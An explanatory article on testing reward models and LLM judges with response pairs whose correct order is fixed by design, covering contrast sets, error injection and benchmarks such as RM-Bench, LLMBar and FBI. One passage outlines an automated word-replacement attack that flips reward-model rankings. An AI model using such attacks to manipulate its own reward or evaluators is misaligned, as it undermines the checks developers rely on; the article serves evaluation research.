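# Testing reward models with response pairs whose correct order is known by design

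## Reward models and tests with a known right answer

A reward model is a machine learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores in two main ways to improve the output of a large language model, called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, have it write several responses to the same prompt, and keep the one with the highest score. In both uses, systematic errors in the scores cause systematic errors in the responses users read.

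A directional expectation test looks for errors in how a reward model ranks responses. The tester prepares two responses to one prompt and makes one better for a reason fixed beforehand, for instance by putting a false statement into the other. The reward model passes if it gives the better response the higher score. The idea comes from software engineering, and testers need it because of how reward models learn.

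### Learning from pairs

People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give an answer a numerical score, so the training data for a reward model consists of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$, and a rejected response $y_r$. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment provides the reward, but in RLHF, as RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, developers learn the reward function from human preferences and so have control over it.

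To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives it in this form, with $R$ for the reward model's score:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin: the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. A margin of zero means a 50% chance that the chosen response wins, and a margin of 2 means about 88%. Training then minimises the average of the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs in the preference data $D$:

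$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, but by less and less as the margin widens. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a tie, and 2.13 at a margin of −2, so it is largest when the rejected response scores well above the chosen one.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change the loss, and a score of 4.48 has no meaning on its own. The loss also has no term for why the chosen response won. If longer answers win more often in the data, a reward model that gives points for length lowers its loss, whether or not the raters cared about length. RLHF Book points out that a single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. The training data seldom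 show which of them decided a given comparison.

### What accuracy on ordinary pairs hides

The usual way to evaluate a reward model is to give it pairs that it has not seen and count how often it ranks them correctly. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, write this pairwise accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[R(x,y_c) > R(x,y_r)\big]$$

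where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is now the evaluation set. Pairwise accuracy is therefore the share of pairs with a positive margin, and random guessing gets 50%. A margin of 0.01 counts for as much as a margin of 5.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on which response pairs it is tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of output pairs. During training, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so benchmark accuracy may be misleading if those responses differ substantially from the ones in the benchmark.

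A more basic difficulty with ordinary pairs is that the two responses differ in many ways at once. Suppose one answer to a history question has the right date, runs to four paragraphs, uses headings and sounds confident, while the other has the wrong date and is two hesitant lines long. A reward model that prefers the first may have responded to the date, or to the length, headings or confident tone. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting patterns, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like expressions among the surface features that reward models often learn instead of quality.

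Benchmark builders have often made the problem worse by taking the better response from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model, to avoid paying for human labels. *RewardBench* (2024), for some time the most popular benchmark for reward models, contains pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Alpaca 7B, a far smaller model, wrote the rejected one. Most of these labels are probably right. But Liu and colleagues object that a reward model can succeed by recognising the stronger model's style, and that the gap in quality is too wide to show whether the reward model would notice a small error.

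*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an obvious formatting artifact in the mathematics part of RewardBench. The chosen responses put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A program could rank those pairs correctly just by looking for the box. By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, but artifacts like this make it hard to tell how much of that score reflects judgement of content.

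*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trained simple classifiers on only the stylistic features of the responses, to measure how well style alone predicts which response was chosen. None got above 65% accuracy. This gives a useful upper limit on how accurate simple classifiers can be with those features, though 65% is still some way above chance. It doesn't show which features a given reward model relies on. To find that out, the tester has to control what differs between the two responses.

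### The oracle problem

Software engineers met a similar difficulty decades earlier. To test a program, they need a procedure for deciding whether its output is correct, called a test oracle. An oracle is trivial for a program that squares numbers, but a practical one may not exist for a weather simulation or a compiler. This is known as the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, notes that when no specification or automated check is adequate, a person must judge the outputs by hand, which is slow and expensive.

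Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test a program without knowing the correct output. Their clearest example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that the path is the shortest. But if the network has no one-way links, the shortest distance from $a$ to $b$ must equal the shortest distance from $b$ to $a$. The tester runs the program again with the end points swapped and compares the two distances. If they differ, the program has a fault.

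This is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between several outputs when the correctness of each one can't be verified. The relation can be an ordering as well as an equality. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. In the survey, a search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and one for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held. The test doesn't require either count to be correct.

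*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a relation of this kind is a necessary condition for correctness. A violation points to a fault, but passing proves little, because a path-finding program that always returned 7 would pass the swapping test every time.

With natural language, even a violation needs checking, because an edit does not always affect the meaning as the tester intended. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier work, including the directional relation that adding positive text to a passage should make its predicted sentiment more positive. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, which failed 18% of the time on average. They then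 checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that only around 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the method's limits when applied to language.

### Three types of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought these ideas into the evaluation of language systems with CheckList, a method and software tool for writing behavioural tests. CheckList has three test types, and the researchers tried all of them on Google's commercial service for sentiment analysis, as it stood in late 2019:

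- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, much like a unit test in programming. The researchers filled in a template to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which are plainly negative. The service got 76.4% of them wrong.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter and expects the output to stay the same. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not alter its sentiment. Changes of place name altered the prediction in 20.8% of cases.
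- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. After the researchers added "You are lame." or a similar phrase to a tweet, its sentiment should not have become more positive. In 34.6% of cases it did, by more than the 0.1 that they allowed as tolerance.

The first type needs a label for every example. The other two compare the system's outputs with each other, so a tester can apply them to any amount of unlabelled text.

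These systems are old, and their failure rates are not evidence about current ones. The contrast between results on constructed tests and accuracy on ordinary sentences is more relevant today. In the same study, two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences with a negation in a standard validation set, but they failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of constructed sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". The validation sentences presumably contained other clues to the sentiment, most of which were missing from the constructed ones.

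### The test as an inequality

A reward model is an obvious candidate for this approach, because it has no oracle: there is no true score to compare 4.48 with. There can be a true order, though, when the tester has made one response worse on purpose. The directional expectation test for a reward model then comes down to one inequality:

$$R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r)$$

Both responses answer the same prompt $x$, and a reward model passes the test when the margin is positive. An invariance test would require the two scores to be equal or nearly equal, so the tester would have to set a tolerance on a scale that varies between reward models. The directional test needs only the sign of the margin. It also works for an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses. If the judge gives a verdict without scores, it must prefer the chosen response to pass.

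Researchers use two versions of the test, which support different conclusions. In one, the tester starts from an existing response $y$ and applies an edit $e$ that damages it, so the expected inequality is $R(x,y) > R(x,e(y))$. If the edit improves the response, the inequality reverses. The original response need not be good, because adding a mistake to a mediocre answer still makes it worse. The expected direction therefore depends only on the edit. Since the two responses are otherwise identical, the tester can attribute the difference in reward to the edit with some confidence. Contrast sets, which are groups of near-identical inputs with different correct answers, rely on the same reasoning.

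In the other version, the tester constructs both responses to a specification instead of editing one to produce the other. The tester can then set several attributes at once and make them conflict, for example by making the correct response short and the incorrect one long. This requires a stronger assumption, that correctness outweighs length for this prompt, whereas the edit version assumes only that a mistake is worse than no mistake. If the reward model fails, the tester also can't tell from the margin alone which difference was responsible.

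### Schrödinger's cat

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct response is a single sentence explaining that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second response is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon in which the states of separate particles are linked. A third response keeps the error and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct response 4.48, the second 4.47 and the third 4.66.

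| Comparison | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response against the one-word error | 4.48 − 4.47 = +0.01 | Pass |
| Correct response against the same error with the longer ending | 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18 | Fail |

The first comparison counts as correct in pairwise accuracy, but it is little evidence that the model can tell the two concepts apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.01 gives the correct response a 50.25% chance of being preferred. The scores are also rounded to two decimals, so the actual margin could be close to zero.

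The reward model fails the second comparison, in which both the key term and the ending differ. The second and third responses differ only in the ending, which raised the score by 0.19, while the correct term raised it by 0.01. Liu and colleagues attribute the preference for the third response to its length. That is plausible, but the extra clause also adds a reasonable remark about quantum mechanics, and a reward model that scored additional content higher would produce the same three scores. Separating the effect of length from that of content would require a fourth response with an equally long ending that adds no information.

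## Contrast sets and minimal edits

The three answers about Schrödinger's cat are nearly identical, but only one of them is correct. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed building groups like this on purpose to supplement ordinary test sets. An expert takes an existing test example, called the pivot, and makes small changes that usually alter the correct answer. One pivot is a sentence that correctly describes two chow dogs in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false.

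Contrast sets were designed to address systematic gaps in datasets. In SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the answer is yes. The gap is in both the training set and the test set, so a model can get many test examples right from vocabulary alone. Collecting more examples in the same way would reproduce the gap. An edited example keeps most of the original's vocabulary and style but has a different correct answer, so a model that relies on vocabulary or style gets it wrong.

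The formal definition uses a distance $d$ between inputs and a small threshold $\epsilon$. The local decision boundary around a pivot $x$ is the set of all inputs within that distance, each with its correct label:

$$B(x) = \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from $B(x)$. Text has no agreed distance function, so Gardner and colleagues let experts judge what counts as close.

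### Scoring whole sets

A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every member right. Over $M$ sets, with $\hat{y}(x')$ for the model's answer, contrast consistency is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \prod_{(x',y')\in C(x_i)} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x') = y'\big]$$

The product is 1 if all the answers in a set are correct and 0 if any is wrong.

Suppose a test has ten contrast sets of four items each, and a model gets 32 of the 40 items right, for an average accuracy of 80%. If the eight errors fill two sets, the other eight sets are fully correct and consistency is also 80%. If the errors fall in eight different sets, only two sets are fully correct and consistency is 20%. If each item independently had an 80% chance of being right, expected consistency would be about 41%, or 0.8 to the fourth power. When sets are the same size, consistency cannot exceed average accuracy.

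Consistency also depends on set size. A model that guesses between two answers gets 25% of two-member sets fully right, but only about 6% of four-member sets. Consistency scores from datasets with different set sizes are therefore hard to compare.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. These are the five datasets for which they report plain accuracy, with the original example counted as a member of its set:

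| Dataset and task | Test set | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM (does an argument support a claim?) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two images?) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| MATRES (which event came first?) | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |

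Each IMDb set pairs an original review with a version edited to have the opposite sentiment. The model's error rate was 6.2% on original reviews and 15.8% on edited ones, and it failed 22.2% of the sets. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, so if the test-set error rate also holds for the reviews chosen as pivots, the model almost never got both versions of a review wrong. Its failures would then nearly always come from giving both versions the same label.

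A grammatical parser showed the same fault more clearly. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" modifies "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs.

Models may have scored lower on the contrast sets because the edited examples were harder. To check, researchers who had not written the edits took the test themselves on at least 100 pairs from each of four datasets. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. On IMDb their score fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6, so difficulty explains little of the model's drop there. A good score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the set covers only a few of the inputs near the original example.

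### What counts as a minimal edit

The edit should be small so that any shortcut that worked on the original still applies to the new version. "Small" can mean that the expert changed few words, one fact, or one attribute, such as sentiment. An edit is often small in all of these ways, but sometimes it is small in only some of them.

A one-word edit can reverse the meaning of a whole text. In PERSPECTRUM, changing "worn" to "banned" in a claim about school uniforms turns an argument against the claim into an argument for it. This is an excellent test item because everything else stays the same. The number of words changed does not measure how much the meaning changed. Deleting "not" from "do not take these medicines together" makes an answer dangerous, while misspelling the manufacturer's name barely matters. Both edits affect one word, but a good reward model should score the original answer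 above the edited one by a much larger margin in the first case.

Conversely, a long rewrite can change only one attribute. To make one negative IMDb review positive, the editor replaced "promising" with "perfect", turned a failure to connect with the audience into a deep connection, and rewrote most of another sentence. The edit is large by word count, but it changes only the sentiment and keeps the same film, structure and subject. However, more rewriting gives more chances for something else to change unnoticed, such as the length or fluency of the prose.

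Changing one fact can also require changing many words. Suppose a biography gives a birth year and then the person's age at six events. If the tester changes only the year, the response contradicts itself six times. A reward model could then score the original higher because it is consistent, even if the model has no information about the correct year. Changing the six ages to match the new year makes the edit longer but isolates the false date better.

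For reward models, a sensible rule is to change one fact or attribute, make any other changes needed for coherence, and check that length, format and tone have stayed the same. Counting words is useful for catching accidental changes, but it's a poor way to define a minimal edit.

Researchers also train models on edited examples of this kind. Gardner and colleagues kept theirs out of training because a model could learn new shortcuts from them.

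### Adversarial examples and paraphrase tests

Testers also make small edits to build adversarial examples and paraphrase tests, but these check for a different error:

| Test | Effect of the edit on the correct answer | How the tester chooses the edit | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | Usually changes it | An expert chooses it without looking at a model's outputs | The model gives a wrong answer, often the old one |
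| Adversarial example | Leaves it unchanged | A person or program looks for edits that mislead a model | The model changes its answer |
| Paraphrase test | Leaves it unchanged | A person or program rewords the input | The model changes its answer |

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, ran adversarial attacks on reward models. In their simplest attack, a program repeatedly replaces words in both responses, keeping replacements that lower the preferred response's score or raise the other's, until the order reverses. Every reward model they attacked was vulnerable, though larger ones were less so. Such attacks show that a program can find harmful edits, but they are weaker evidence of how often a reward model fails on edits that weren't chosen to mislead it.

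A paraphrase test measures invariance, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would pass it but fail every directional test. A reward model whose scores changed with every change of wording might do well on some contrast sets and badly on paraphrases. The word "consistency" can be confusing because earlier language research mostly used it for invariance under rewording, whereas contrast consistency requires the answer to change when the correct answer does.

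### Contrast Instructions

A tester can also edit the instruction given to a reward model and leave the responses unchanged. Shen and colleagues built a benchmark this way, called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two similar instructions, $I^A$ and $I^B$, with their preferred responses, $r^A$ and $r^B$. In one item, $I^A$ asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and $I^B$ asks for those in additive models. $r^A$ is cyan, magenta and yellow, and $r^B$ is red, green and blue. Both responses are true statements about colour, so only the instruction determines which one is right.

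The benchmark has two measures, each the share of items that satisfy an inequality:

$$\text{response consistency:}\quad R(I^A, r^A) > R(I^A, r^B)$$

$$\text{instruction consistency:}\quad R(I^A, r^A) > R(I^B, r^A)$$

Testing response consistency means swapping the response under a fixed instruction, as in an ordinary directional expectation test, while testing instruction consistency means swapping the instruction and keeping the response fixed.

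Shen and colleagues collected the items automatically from the test portions of four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They used SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into vectors, to find pairs of instructions with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The upper limit was meant to exclude instructions with the same meaning. They then trained reward models based on LLaMA-7B on the same datasets:

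| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model for each dataset | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| One reward model for all four datasets | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| Humans | 82.8% | 81.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The separate reward models averaged 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from the same datasets, so they had learned something about which responses people prefer. But they had apparently learned little about matching responses to instructions.

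A reward model that ignored the instruction would produce much the same result. It would always prefer the same response, say $r^A$, which is right under $I^A$ and wrong under $I^B$, so its response consistency would average exactly 50% over both instructions. If the measure required both comparisons to be right, as contrast consistency does, the model would score zero. Shen and colleagues count the comparisons separately, so their averages can't distinguish a reward model that ignores the instruction from one that guesses.

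Ordinary pairs rarely expose this fault because both responses usually attempt the same task. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a similar finding for mathematics reward models. When a reward model chose the best of several solutions, removing the question from its input made little difference to the results. Shuffling the questions so that they no longer matched the solutions worsened the results most. The reward models could evidently use the question, but they could usually rank solutions to the same problem without it.

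The automatic collection also produced some doubtful items. One paraphrasing item pairs two posts reporting that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in an American football draft, and either rewording would nearly fit either post. A summarisation item pairs a story about a New York woman made homeless by a storm with one about a couple in Devon dealing with infertility. These stories are so different that the item is hardly a minimal contrast and should be easy, yet response consistency on the summarisation items was only 47.7%.

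The human scores come from a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 items, so they are approximate. Based on these scores, up to a fifth of the items may be ambiguous, mislabelled or very hard, which isn't enough to explain the 29-point gap between people and reward models.

More recent reward models do better on a related test. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each task, each in a different style, and then write a new prompt for each response that made it the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and rank the right response first 25% of the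 time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best at pairwise comparison among the 24 reward models tested, got 69.97% of the pairs right and ranked the right response first 49.16% of the time.

This reward model does use the prompt, but it still ranks the wrong response first about half the time. The gap between its two scores again shows that requiring several comparisons to be right at once lowers the result. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, and people inspected 20% of the items, so some errors may come from unclear prompts.

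### Is instruction consistency a fair test?

Shen and colleagues expected reward models to do worse on instruction consistency, because training ranks responses to one instruction and never ranks instructions for one response. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores any constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so this constant, or offset, can differ from prompt to prompt, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) points out. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

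| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction B | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a reward model gives responses A and B a score of 2 under their own instructions and 0 under each other's. It passes every comparison. If we add 3 to both scores for instruction B, making them 3 and 5, the model still scores the right response to each instruction higher by 2, and its training loss is unchanged. But response A now scores 3 under the wrong instruction and 2 under its own, so the model fails the instruction consistency test.

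Response B still passes that test, by 5 to 0. The two instruction margins are therefore −1 and 5, which add up to 4, as do the two response margins of 2 and 2. The totals are equal for any four scores, because each is the sum of the two matched scores minus the sum of the two mismatched ones. The offsets determine how the total is split between the two instruction comparisons. The split between the two response comparisons depends on how highly the reward model scores each response regardless of the instruction. Because the offsets don't affect the total, a tester can use it to check whether a reward model matches responses to instructions.

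*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports an offset larger than the effect of matching a response to its original prompt. The researchers used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Responses written for prompts with a white person scored 0.331 higher under those prompts than under the versions with a black person. Responses written for the versions with a black person also scored higher under the prompts with a white person, by 0.153. Averaging the two differences gives an offset of about 0.24 in favour of the prompts with a white person, while the bonus for matching the original prompt was about 0.09.

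The responses were identical, so this was an invariance test, and it should expose the offset as a bias. In an instruction consistency test, the same offset would make responses to one group of prompts fail on average and responses to the other group pass.

Whether such failures matter depends on how developers use the scores. When they choose the best of several responses to one prompt, the offset makes no difference because it is the same for every response. But developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses across many prompts, and then the offset can affect which responses they keep.

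In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on a separate set of reference responses to the same prompt, and selected again. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a reward model trained only on pairwise preferences. So in this dataset, the part of the score shared by all responses to a prompt, which pairwise training does not constrain, still carried useful information about quality.

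Instruction consistency is therefore a reasonable test for reward models that compare scores across prompts. If a reward model only ranks responses to the same prompt, failing this test is weak evidence of a fault, and response consistency is the fairer measure.

### Answers to a neighbouring instruction

LLMBar, a benchmark for LLM judges, also tests whether a response answers the right instruction, but makes the wrong response more attractive. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built it from 419 response pairs, of which 319 form an adversarial set. The largest part of that set consists of 134 "neighbour" items, made in these steps:

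1. The researchers take an instruction and find the most similar other instruction in the same dataset, subject to an upper limit on similarity.
2. A relatively weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, answers the original instruction. This becomes the chosen response.
3. The rejected response is the dataset's existing answer to the neighbouring instruction. It comes from a stronger source: ChatGPT, an earlier OpenAI model or a person.
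4. Four judges based on ChatGPT compare the responses in both orders, giving eight verdicts. The researchers discard the item if most of the verdicts are correct.
5. The researchers check the remaining items by hand, and correct or remove any without a clear right answer.

The rejected response is often better written, but it answers a different question. In a sample of 60 adversarial items, two of the researchers who hadn't curated the benchmark agreed on 57. This agreement is much higher than on most preference data, and is evidence that the labels are correct.

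| Model | Neighbour items | Average of the four adversarial subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on labels from language models | 17.9% | 31.1% |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 38.1% | 38.0% |
| SteamSHP, a model trained to compare two responses | 23.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4 as a judge, basic prompt | 64.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4 as a judge, best prompt | 85.4% | 82.8% |

The two reward models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they systematically preferred the wrong response. Some of this is due to the fourth step, which kept the items that ChatGPT-based judges got wrong. Gardner and colleagues avoided using a model in this way because it biases the test towards that model's weaknesses. The 17.9% score therefore doesn't estimate the reward model's accuracy on unfiltered items. On LLMBar's other 100 pairs, which the researchers took from existing preference data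 and cleaned, the two reward models scored 68% and 70%.

GPT-4's performance as a judge depended substantially on its prompt. Adding a few general rules to the basic prompt, such as to check first whether the response carries out the instruction, raised its score on neighbour items from 64.2% to 78.7%. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the mismatches that it had overlooked or underweighted with the basic prompt.

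Small judges still often get the adversarial items wrong. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) trained judges based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on about 100,000 response pairs. Averaged over the four adversarial subsets, the 8B judge scored 56.1% and the 14B judge 55.0%. Further training on human votes between chatbots raised the scores to 59.6% and 57.1%. The paper's own method, which uses the judge's internal activations to estimate when its verdicts are reliable and adjusts training accordingly, reached 65.0% and 70.2%. All of these scores are below the 73.1% that GPT-4 achieved with a basic prompt in 2023, but we can't infer from such small judges how the strongest current models would do.

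## Injecting errors into good responses

The two responses in each of LLMBar's neighbour items come from different sources, so they differ in style as well as in the question they answer. The simplest directional pair avoids the difference in style because it consists of a good response and a copy of it with one injected error.

Suppose a response contains the sentence "Water boils at about 100 °C at sea level and about 90 °C at 3,000 metres." The tester then takes these steps:

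1. Choose the type of error, such as a wrong number.
2. Make the edit. A program can swap one number for another by a fixed rule, or a language model can follow an instruction to insert one numerical error.
3. Check that the error is there. Changing 90 to 91 hardly makes the sentence wrong, because it says "about". Changing 90 to 110 does.
4. Check that nothing else has changed. A language model may also have shortened the next sentence or removed a heading.

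If the third step goes wrong, the label may be false. If the fourth goes wrong, the tester can't attribute a failure to the injected error, even if the label is right.

### How far should the score fall?

Before LLM judges were common, researchers injected errors into texts to test the automatic metrics that scored translations, summaries and other generated text. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) tested 25 metrics on six tasks. It introduced 34 templates for editing a text, most of which damage one aspect of the text's quality. One template turns "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday".

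A good metric should lower its score after such an edit, and Sai and colleagues also wanted to know whether it fell far enough. Fifteen annotators rated how much each template alters a sentence, from 0 to 10. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the deviation for an original text $y$ and its edited version $\hat{y}$ is

$$s = \big(h(\hat{y}) - h(y)\big) - \big(f(\hat{y}) - f(y)\big)$$

where $h$ is the human score and $f$ is the metric's. If people think an edit costs 0.8 and the metric's score falls by only 0.1, then $s$ is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7. A negative value means that the metric underreacted.

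BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, all based on pretrained language models, were among the metrics that agreed best with human ratings of ordinary outputs. But when a template negated a translation or changed its names or numbers, their penalties differed substantially from those humans gave. In dialogue, no metric was sensitive to replacing a reply with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?"

The deviation depends on a penalty, which a directional test doesn't need. The annotators set one penalty per template, so changing a name carries the same penalty whether the name is the point of the sentence or a passing detail. The deviation is therefore more informative about averages than about single sentences.

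### FBI's 22 types of error

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to LLM judges. Its benchmark, FBI, contains 2,400 edited answers. Of these, 1,884 have one of 22 types of error, and the other 516 have changes that should not affect the score.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and then added errors to them, following separate instructions for each error type. It sometimes made a different change from the one requested, or described the right change but failed to make it. Seventeen graduate students therefore compared the edited answers with the originals, using a tool that highlighted the differences. They kept an edit as an error only if they thought the edited answer deserved a lower score. The students moved some of the harmless edits out of the error categories. The rest are paraphrases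 by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked only a sample of these.

The researchers tested judges in three ways:

- Scored alone: the judge scores the original and the edited answer separately. It detects the error if the edited answer scores lower.
- Side by side: the judge sees both answers and picks one or declares a tie. It does this twice, with the order swapped, and detects the error if it picks the original both times.
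- With a reference: the judge scores the edited answer while it can see the original, labelled as the reference answer. It detects the error if it gives less than 10 out of 10.

The table shows the share of errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed as a judge, calculated from the paper's counts. For the first two modes, the table uses results from the prompt with the fewest misses among the five tested.

| Ability | Injected error | Scored alone | Side by side | With a reference |
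|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | Incoherent passage | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| | Vague or irrelevant content | 67% | 46% | 36% |
| | Inconsistent tone or terms | 58% | 81% | 37% |
| | Grammar | 57% | 63% | 11% |
| | Chronology or logical order | 75% | 100% | 66% |
| | Spelling | 80% | 89% | 14% |
| Facts | Fact replaced by a related false one | 51% | 36% | 1% |
| | Wrong name | 51% | 31% | 9% |
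| | False fact added | 56% | 40% | 3% |
| | Wrong number | 59% | 39% | 8% |
| | Fact negated | 46% | 33% | 0% |
| | Key fact removed | 64% | 93% | 52% |
| Following instructions | Wrong assumption added | 85% | 98% | 62% |
| | Less than requested | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| | More than requested | 38% | 20% | 44% |
| | Format ignored | 58% | 46% | 43% |
| | Requested sequence ignored | 59% | 90% | 80% |
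| Reasoning | Calculation | 23% | 27% | 4% |
| | Number miscopied from the question | 14% | 17% | 5% |
| | Only the final answer wrong | 44% | 23% | 1% |
| | Wrong units | 21% | 45% | 13% |
| | Wrong formula | 22% | 27% | 1% |
| All 1,884 errors | | 48% | 48% | 21% |

The miss rate depends heavily on the type of error. With a reference, GPT-4 Turbo missed 26% of long-form errors overall, but 2% of incoherent passages and 66% of chronology errors. It caught reasoning errors much more often than problems of order or completeness.

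Some misses have more to do with the prompt than with the judge's ability. The side-by-side prompt in the table included a criterion for each kind of question. For factual questions, it was hallucination, or made-up content. Removing a key fact from an answer adds no made-up content, so a tie is a reasonable verdict on that criterion. When asked which answer was better overall, GPT-4 Turbo missed 65% of the removed facts, compared with 93% under the hallucination criterion.

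The low figures in the last column also overstate how well the models detect errors, because the models mark down harmless edits too. GPT-4 Turbo gave a perfect score to only 63% of the harmless edits, so by the same rule it "detected" errors in the other 37%. Llama 3 70B gave a perfect score to about 3% of the answers with errors, but to only 13% of the harmless ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate on comparable harmless edits.

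Among the judges that scored each answer on its own, GPT-4 Turbo did best, detecting 51% of the errors, compared with 42% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 30% for Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these percentages are out of date, but the study is still useful for showing how the scoring method affects the result.

### Scoring alone and side by side

When a judge scores answers one at a time, it can miss a small error because the original answer and the one with the error both get the top score. The five prompts that Doddapaneni and colleagues tried this way missed between 48% and 69% of the errors. The three worst added a scoring rubric, a named criterion or both, and the rubric prompts used a scale of only 1 to 3. A very good answer with one wrong number may still deserve a 3 on that scale. Extending the scale to 5 points helped only slightly, so coarse scores are at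 most part of the explanation.

A judge can also notice an error without lowering the score. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo read the judge's explanations for the 904 errors counted as missed in the first column, and it found that 140 explanations mentioned a mistake. In the other 85% or so, the judge apparently didn't notice the error.

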